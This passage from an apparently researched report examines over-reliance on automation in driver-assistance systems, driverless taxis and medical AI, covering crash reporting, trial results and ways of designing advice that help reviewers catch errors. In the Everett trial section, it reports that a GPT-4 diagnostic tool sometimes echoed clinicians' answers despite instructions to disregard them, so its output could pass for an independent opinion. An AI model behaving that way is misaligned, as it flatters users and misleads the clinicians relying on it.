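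Di Santi and Florida also propose a dependency ratio, which divides the AI's score on its own by the score of the person and AI together. They treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.0 as a sign that people may be delegating too much. They describe these thresholds as heuristic and have tested them only in a simulation. The ratio seems likely to mislead when the AI is accurate. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer raises that to 99%, the ratio is 0.96, even though the reviewer has removed four-fifths of the AI's errors.

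Near misses and late corrections are closer to the harm itself. A near miss occurs when, for example, a pharmacist stops a wrong prescription that a doctor has approved. A late correction comes after the decision has taken effect, as when false citations were replaced in the published MAHA report. Both show that an error got past a reviewer, but an increase may only mean that staff are more willing to report errors or that the organisation handles more cases. A decrease may mean that nobody is looking for errors.

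Surveys can reveal misunderstandings before they cause an accident. The NTSB describes a study of owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. These owners also reported doing more non-driving activities. A survey measures only what people believe and admit to, so it can't replace observation. But a company should worry if 52% of owners are comfortable treating its system as fully self-driving when it needs constant supervision.

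Public collections of failures are the weakest of these signals. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of over-reliance incidents has grown since 2015, but so has the use of AI, and the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

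Serious crashes should be the easiest signal to collect. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on within the 30 seconds before the crash, though they can report only the crashes they know about.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after 32 days. A state police officer had asked the NTSB about BlueCruise, and the NTSB then contacted Ford. The car had sent Ford some data about the crash, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

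The NTSB compared manufacturers' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Yet by the 2023 model year, more than half of new cars from nine major manufacturers other than Tesla, including Ford, had systems that could steer and control speed.

Tesla's 85% share of the reported crashes partly reflects how the company learns of them. It learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics, data that cars send wirelessly to the manufacturer, while most of Ford's reports with a known source came from drivers or their representatives. Excluding all crashes that manufacturers found through telematics, Tesla's share drops to a little over half. The remaining gap could reflect how many cars each company has sold, how much people use the systems, or how safe the systems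 are. Nobody can work out which without the number of miles driven with automation on, a figure the NTSB asked for in 2017.

Manufacturers no longer have to report a crash involving partial automation merely because a car needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. Truck Driver News' *Automated vehicles face new crash reporting review* confirms that towing alone now triggers a report only for fully automated systems. Consumer Reports argued that the government should have strengthened the crash reporting programme to deal with underreporting.

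Even incomplete reports can expose a pattern when investigators combine them with other sources. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which sells devices that add partial automation to existing cars. Cars using them had hit stopped or slow vehicles in five crashes, two of which killed a total of three people. The agency found the crashes through manufacturers' reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert could find only four of the five in the public data.

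### What the cars did not record

A manufacturer that learns of a crash may still lack the data to explain it. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash, so investigators don't know whether its sensors ever detected the Honda. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. In the Philadelphia crash, the module worked but was designed to record only the last two seconds before impact. Neither car recorded whether the system for following speed limits was on.

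Ford had to help extract the automation data, and needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system to do it. According to the NTSB, neither its own investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on without this help.

US rules set standards for the recorders that store a car's speed and braking before a crash, but do not require any data about automation. In 2024, NHTSA extended the recording from 5 to 20 seconds but still did not require automation data. It then planned a rule that would have covered automation, but dropped the plan in 2025. European rules already require new passenger cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems, which in practice includes automatic steering and cruise control.

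The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of a reportable crash and to record at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and any faults. These would be large improvements, but the list does not specifically mention gaze. In the San Antonio crash, only the record of the driver's glances showed how little he watched the road in the last five seconds. A recorder meant to reveal over-reliance should therefore also keep at least 30 seconds of gaze data.

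Hospitals can create the same gap if they keep only the signed report. To find out whether AI misled a radiologist, an investigator would need to know which version of the software she used, what it displayed and when, and what she changed. A health agency needs similar records for its drafts, including which passages a model wrote and who checked each source.

### When to start an inquiry

A low threshold catches problems early but wastes time on false alarms. If a hospital group checks 40 teams every month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold by luck, it will investigate an average of two blameless teams a month. For most signals, no study has established the right threshold. The thresholds below are illustrative starting points that an organisation should adjust to its own records. Crossing any of them justifies a closer look before anyone assigns blame.

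| Signal | Threshold for an inquiry | Where the threshold comes from | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Falls by 20 points, with about 100 known errors in each period | Illustrative | The remaining errors are harder to spot |
| One person's drill score | Well below colleagues' scores after about 214 tests | Test count from Buser and colleagues' airport average; "well below" is illustrative | She received harder tests |
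| Errors in a random sample of accepted outputs | Twice the usual number | Illustrative | A software update made the system worse |
| Agreement rate | Rises by 2 points with no change in the system or cases | Illustrative | Reviewers reject fewer correct outputs |
| Driver's gaze | Away from the road for more than 3 seconds at once, or 10 seconds in 30 | Euro NCAP's rules for warning drivers | The driver is checking a mirror or looking for a junction |
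| Review time | Less than a quarter of normal reading time | Illustrative | The reviewer had already read a printed copy |
| Unaided performance | Falls by 10 points on an equally hard test of at least 200 cases | Illustrative | The person was tired or didn't try |
| Near misses and late corrections | Double within three months, relative to the number of cases | Illustrative | Staff have started to report more of them |
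| Crash with partial automation on in the last 30 seconds | Any death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | NHTSA's reporting order | Another driver caused the crash |

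## Deciding which tasks still need a person

When an inquiry finds that reviewers rarely catch a system's errors, most organisations will try to make the reviewers check more carefully. Organisations should also ask whether the review is worth keeping, because people who check a very accurate system can make its results worse.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a doctor working alone is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree on about 140, and the AI will be right in about 95 of those and the doctor in about 45. If the doctor always insists on her own answer, accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, she overrules about two correct AI answers for every wrong one she fixes. She improves on the AI only if she can tell which disagreements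 she is likely to be right about.

A doctor is less able to correct an AI's errors if they both find the same cases hard. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical analysis, describes highly correlated errors as shared blind spots. If the doctor misjudges every case that the AI misjudges, plus another 5%, she can't catch any of its errors and can only add her own.

The strongest argument against requiring a person to approve every output applies where the system is more accurate than people and they can't tell when it is wrong. Both conditions can hold in medicine. The nurses in Morey's experiment could not reliably recognise misleading predictions, and the physicians using GPT-4 in Goh's trial scored far lower than the model alone.

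### When a review is worth having

A review does more good than harm when:

errors prevented × harm of each > errors introduced × harm of each + cost of delay

In a hypothetical example, an AI sorts 10,000 patients' messages into urgent and routine, and its only mistakes are 200 urgent messages that it marks as routine. A nurse who reviews every message catches 80 of these mistakes (40%), but she also wrongly marks 98 routine messages as urgent, which is 1% of the messages the AI got right. If every mistake counts equally, her review makes the results worse, because the total rises from 200 mistakes to 218.

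But a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary appointment. Suppose the first does 10 units of harm, the second does 1, and waiting for the nurse harms each patient by an average of 0.05 units.

| What the nurse reviews | Harm prevented | Harm from wrong overrides | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 messages | 800 | 98 | 500 | 202 |
| All 10,000, after an update cuts the AI's mistakes to 50 | 200 | 100 | 500 | −400 |
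| Only the 1,000 messages the AI is least sure about, which contain 150 of the original 200 mistakes | 600 | 9 | 50 | 541 |

Reviewing a tenth of the messages more than doubles the benefit, because most of the AI's mistakes are among the messages it is unsure about. If the mistakes were spread evenly, reviewing 1,000 messages would bring a net benefit of only about 20.

The result also depends on the weights, which people can reasonably dispute. If a missed emergency were only five times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, reviewing every message would do more harm than good even before the update.

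### Experiments on people working with AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis pooling the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

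In one case described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. Comparing the collaboration only with people working alone would hide the fact that it did worse than the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses from combining people and AI occurred in decision-making tasks, while content creation showed gains, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

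Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The better of two measured scores is also more likely to have been inflated by chance, so the true loss may be slightly smaller. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

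Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, since tasks that are easy to divide may suit collaboration anyway. But it makes sense that a person adds more by handling the parts the AI does badly than by repeating the rest.

### Trials of AI in breast screening

Breast screening is a direct test of how much human review a service needs, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that the work is repetitive and radiologists are scarce.

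In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The figures below come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and from Sánchez.

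| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. They matter because they include the cancers that readers missed. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

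This is reassuring after Taib's experiment, in which readers missed many cancers that the AI had not marked. Readers may have missed such cancers in MASAI too, but the system's benefits made up for those misses.

It is less clear how much the extra cancers matter. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, but others might never have caused harm, and finding those is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is genuine, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, as Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

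At least one radiologist still read every image in MASAI. The trial supports dropping the second reader for most women, but it did not test screening without a radiologist.

Researchers in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had marked it. This method did better than conventional reading. It saves no reading time, but the AI can't influence the radiologists' first judgement.

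Better software won't necessarily make the remaining human reader less important. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45%. The update mainly improved the software on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

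Some eye screening already works without a specialist reading the images. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system checked 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend that a physician review the findings of such systems to avoid false positives. But an eye examination after a positive result would expose most false alarms. The greater danger is to the one in eight patients with the disease whom the system clears, because a physician who reviews only positive results will not see their images.

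### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Driverless taxis are the clearest example in transport of removing people from routine decisions. Remote staff guide the cars in some situations, but nobody watches each journey. Nearly all the useful evidence concerns Waymo, because other companies do not publish how far their cars drive.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. The researchers work for the insurer-funded IIHS. During the study period, companies had to report even minor bumps to the government, whereas people often don't report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read each account and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles.

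| | IIHS study | Waymo's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer | Not in the main results |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not reported separately | 95% fewer |
| Source of the mileage | Waymo | Waymo |

The IIHS result is based on 64 crashes involving driverless cars. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, a gap much too large to be due to chance. The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, but Kidd warned in KJZZ's *Study shows Waymos get in 68% fewer crashes than humans* (2026) that there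 were too few crashes to compare cities.

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence of safety on the roads covered, which are mostly city streets. The company's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its cities get little or no snow. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped.

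The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Comparing the cars with that average is the right way to decide whether a city would be safer if taxis like these replaced ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober driver who is paying attention.

Cicchino found no drop in crashes from partial automation, but these cars still need a driver. BlueCruise ignores stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, so a car using it without a driver would be far more dangerous. Waymo's cars, by contrast, have expensive sensors, detailed maps and software built to do all the driving within a limited area.

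### What high average accuracy can hide

A low crash rate can conceal rare but serious failures. Smart Cities Dive notes that Waymo cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Most such incidents cause no crash, so they barely affect the crash rate, but one of them could kill several people. This is a good reason to look for particular failures, but a weaker reason to have somebody watch every journey, since people are bad at catching rare events.

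Accuracy can also change when a system is used somewhere new. Sánchez describes a deployed model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did poorly when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it would have ranked the first as higher-risk about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone can discover this by comparing thousands of predictions with patients' outcomes, but a doctor who sees a few alerts a day could hardly notice it.

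Some decisions need a person even if a system would predict the outcome more accurately. Software may estimate the chance that a shadow is cancer, but the patient must decide whether to consent to a biopsy. It may also estimate how many deaths a pipeline rule would prevent, but an official must decide what cost is acceptable and answer to the public for that choice. The need for a person to make these decisions doesn't justify having someone sign off every calculation behind them. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which people take the blame for a system's failures. A reviewer who signs off hundreds of outputs a day with no real chance of catching an error is in that position.

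### Choosing among four arrangements

| Arrangement | Transport example | Health example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every case | A driver supervises partial automation | Radiologists read every mammogram | The person catches serious errors and has time to act |
| A person reviews selected cases | A remote assistant answers a driverless car's question | A second radiologist reads only high-scoring mammograms | The system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong |
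| A person supervises the whole system | A safety team studies a fleet's crashes and can close routes | A hospital audits a prediction model and can switch it off | Errors show up across many cases better than in one |
| No person takes part in routine decisions | Emergency braking stops a car | Software screens for retinopathy without a specialist | Review would come too late or add more harm than it prevents |

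An organisation can combine these. Waymo uses the second and third. A hospital that lets software screen eyes without a person should still audit the results.

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose closer human involvement where the risk is higher. Risk is a reasonable place to start, but it matters more whether a person would improve the decision. Failures in emergency braking can kill people, for example, yet a driver who had to approve the braking would usually hit the obstacle first.

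To find out whether a task still needs a person, an organisation can record the system's answer, the reviewer's final answer and, once it is known, the correct answer. It can then count the errors that reviewers prevented and introduced, and weigh them by harm. Before it stops reviewing every case, it should also check that it can use the system's scores to identify most of the system's serious errors. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial like MASAI, with a limit on acceptable harm set in advance.

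Before its staff move from reviewing selected cases to supervising the whole system, an organisation also needs evidence about rare failures. If a system handles *n* cases without a severe failure, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that severe failures happen less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases in which someone checked the outcome and found no severe failure. Outsiders should be able to examine the data, and somebody must have the power to stop the system quickly. Supervisors can reduce their oversight further only if the organisation would still detect failures and could correct them before they did much harm.

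A major software update, a new group of patients or a new type of road makes some of the old evidence obsolete. KJZZ reports, for example, that Waymo is gradually restoring freeway routes after upgrading how its cars handle construction zones. An organisation should restore closer review when a new kind of serious failure appears, provided that people can catch it. In the Austin school bus case, the remote assistant did not catch the failure.

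## Designing advice so that people keep judging it

When a task still needs people, the way a system presents its advice affects how many errors they catch. Designers choose whether and when advice appears, what form it takes, what evidence comes with it and what people must do to accept it. Some popular designs do little to help people catch errors, and a few make them more likely to accept bad advice.

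### Whether advice appears

A system can withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 30 of those errors fall among the 100 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If it withholds advice on those 100, the error rate of the advice it gives drops from 5% to 2.2%. The person using the tool then judges those 100 cases without being swayed by the 30 wrong suggestions, but she also loses the 70 correct ones.

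When an AI sometimes withholds advice, people also treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that always gave advice, and the other had one that sometimes withheld it and told them it advised selectively. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own opinions. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

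In this experiment, the AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it did give was always sound. The result therefore shows how people react to a selective adviser, but not whether they would catch more of its errors.

In health care, a more serious danger is that people will take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. The readers in Taib's mammography experiment missed many cancers that the tool had not marked. A screening tool that abstains should therefore display a notice that it has not assessed the image.

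### When advice appears

Designers can also delay advice until the person has begun to think for herself. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance of advice so that people reason about the case. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

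*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared different ways of presenting AI advice. The study analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

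| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people who never saw the AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing did not raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain. Participants found the forcing designs more complex to use. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer recording an answer first over a simple delay.

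A newer trial found no advantage in having doctors answer before they saw the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, clinicians scored 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

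Clinicians who answered before the AI took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds for those who answered after it. Among clinicians who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for an AI study probably like AI more than most.

Having clinicians answer first may not have helped partly because the AI's answer was then no longer independent of theirs. Clinicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI sometimes followed those answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A clinician could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion. The software should store the AI's answer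 before the AI receives the clinician's.

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the advice, so their trial shows which order gives better diagnoses with a good AI but doesn't test which order best protects against a bad AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric violence-risk decisions. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. When a design requires a first answer, people can also enter a careless one just to unlock the advice.

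Delay is harder to justify in an emergency. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 medical providers to decide quickly whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With summarised patient information and a recommendation, providers decided correctly more often than with no AI and took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong. The recommendation came at the end of each case, after many providers had already formed a view. Showing it late gets some of the benefit of forcing without adding a step, but in a real emergency nobody knows in advance when the last piece of information will arrive.

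### What form the advice takes

A system can tell someone what to do or only point out what it has found. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) tested both approaches on 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians, who decided whether to send medical help or police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

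A recommendation lets a person skip the decision that a flag would leave to her. Flags can still mislead people, though. The nurses in Morey's experiment saw only a predicted risk, with no instruction, and it misled them badly.

Offering several answers may discourage further thought, although it seems like another way to encourage it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases, most with advice from GPT-4. When both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time if it headed a list of five possibilities, compared with about 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning or with little or no explanation. This may be because a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering other diagnoses.

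Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Some of this gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 65% for its first choice when it produced a list. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have identified the best one by asking them.

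### When explanations help

Explaining how a system reached its answer often just makes the answer more convincing, when it should help people spot errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

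Visual explanations can also fail to help people judge AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people reading X-rays generally became less accurate after they saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that influenced the AI. They improved again when they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence.

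*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

In an experiment with mazes, an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of four exits, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference, because people could solve the maze themselves with little more effort than checking the route. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted its errors about as often as with no explanation, since following the words was almost as tedious as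 solving the maze.

In a further test, the software coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance, so the reward for being right matters as well as the effort of checking.

Explanations work unusually well for mazes, because anyone can see that a route crosses a wall. The reasoning behind a wrong diagnosis may contain no visible mistake. But the principle still helps in deciding what evidence to show. If an AI draft of a safety rule cites a study, a link to the relevant passage makes the citation much easier to check. Three paragraphs on why the study is convincing give the official more to read and may persuade her not to open it.

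### How sure the system is

People can use confidence displays to decide which answers to check most carefully, if the numbers are right. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. But a system can be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated for a particular group. If a tool shows 90% confidence for 1,000 patients, and is right for 95% of the 900 with common conditions and 45% of the 100 with rare ones, it is right for 900 patients overall, which matches its stated confidence. A doctor who relied on that figure for a patient with a rare condition would trust an answer that has a 55% chance of being wrong.

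People may also ignore the confidence an AI reports. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed its uncertainty, and agreed with its wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that in a question-answering task, the AI's stated confidence barely predicted whether people switched to its answer, but it also cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis.

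The best recent evidence for such displays comes from the trial in which cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Using outside models means ChatGPT doesn't rate its own recommendations, but models that share a weakness could give a dangerous error a green light. Because physicians saw all the cues together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

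### What it takes to accept advice

The last chance to prompt a check comes when the person accepts the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding friction at critical points, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, but this works only while people notice it. If a confirmation box appears on 200 cases a day and the AI is wrong in two, a doctor learns within a week to click through it. If the box appears on only the ten least certain cases and one of the errors is among them, one box in ten marks a real error, but the other error gets no box.

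Frequent prompts also cause alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to any of them. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found weighing AI output so burdensome that they disregarded it entirely. Writing a reason takes more effort than clicking, but people can paste the same sentence every time. Mastrianni and colleagues report that ophthalmologists disliked having to justify certain decisions because it added steps to their work.

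A prompt could instead show evidence against the advice. Everett's system listed the findings for and against each diagnosis, which is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. All the clinicians using AI had this feature, so the trial can't show how much it contributed. The system also failed to display the comparison in 10% of cases where the clinician answered first. If every correct answer comes with objections, people may start rejecting good advice or ignoring the objections.

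A second reader is the most expensive safeguard and needs to be independent. Suppose two radiologists each miss 30% of the cancers an AI overlooks. Both will miss only 9% if their misses are unrelated, but they may both miss the full 30% if they look at the AI's unmarked image first and are reassured by it in the same way. In that case, the hospital has paid for a second reading without any benefit.

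### Redesigning a screening reader's screen

Many of these choices come together on the screen of a radiologist who reads mammograms alone with AI. Suppose the AI's marks currently appear as soon as she opens an image. A better sequence would be:

1. The image opens without marks, and the radiologist records her rating and any suspicious spots.
2. The software shows the AI's marks, which the AI has produced without seeing her answer. It does not suggest a BI-RADS category, and it distinguishes "nothing suspicious found" from "not assessed".
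3. She may change her rating. The software keeps both versions.
4. If she drops a suspicious finding after seeing the AI's result, the case goes to a second radiologist, who sees neither answer at first.

The new sequence is mainly meant to help radiologists find cancers that the AI fails to mark. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 60 have cancer, and the AI marks 50 of them along with 500 healthy women. If the new sequence fully restored the radiologist's unaided performance, she would find about seven of the ten unmarked cancers instead of four, based on the detection rates in Taib's experiment.

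If the extra step takes 5 seconds for unmarked images and 20 seconds for marked ones, it adds about 16 hours of reading. If 300 cases also go to a second radiologist for a minute each, the total is about 21 hours, or seven for each extra cancer found. That seems worthwhile, but the estimate is optimistic. Taib's cases were not typical of screening, and the radiologist would first search without the AI's guidance, which might slow her down. She might also begin to enter "normal" without looking, because she knows the AI's marks come next. A service could detect this by checking how often her first ratings miss obvious cancers.

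### Keeping a driver involved

A driver has no time to record her judgement before the car steers. Carmakers can keep her involved by having the system share the steering with her, limiting the roads and speeds at which it operates, and giving warnings in stages.

In shared steering, the driver and the car both apply force to the wheel, so the driver can feel what the car is doing and overrule it. *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005) tested this with 11 people in a driving simulator. Assistance through the wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by 29%. The reduced need to look also carries a risk, because drivers may look less for stopped cars.

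How often the car helps can also affect how well drivers steer when the help stops. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015), Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter compared continuous steering guidance with guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre. All versions prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and drivers preferred it. But when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had received it continuously briefly steered worse, while those who had received it only occasionally did not.

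Limits on speed and location work even when the driver isn't paying attention. Under the same assumptions used for the San Antonio crash (a 2-second response and hard braking on a dry road), a car needs about 118 metres to stop from the Philadelphia driver's 72 mph, but about 61 metres from the 45 mph limit. These limits depend on the car having correct information, though, and Ford's speed-limit system would have allowed 65 mph through those roadworks.

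Staged alerts start with a message and become harder to ignore. New Autopilot users in Mueller's study learned from them to respond sooner, but the San Antonio driver looked up after a warning and then went back to his screen.

### Redesigning a highway assistance system

A system like BlueCruise could combine all three measures.

| Change | Error it targets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free steering works only up to 65 mph, and never above the speed limit | Trusting the car to stop for a stationary vehicle that its cruise control ignores | At 65 mph, 100 miles takes 92 minutes, compared with 80 at 75 mph |
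| Above 65 mph, the driver steers and the car helps only when it drifts from the lane centre | Letting attention wander at high speed | More effort on long journeys |
| A second attention warning within 30 seconds ends hands-free steering, and the car slows gently until the driver takes the wheel | Looking up just long enough to stop a warning | Some attentive drivers lose the feature, and a slowing car may be hit from behind |

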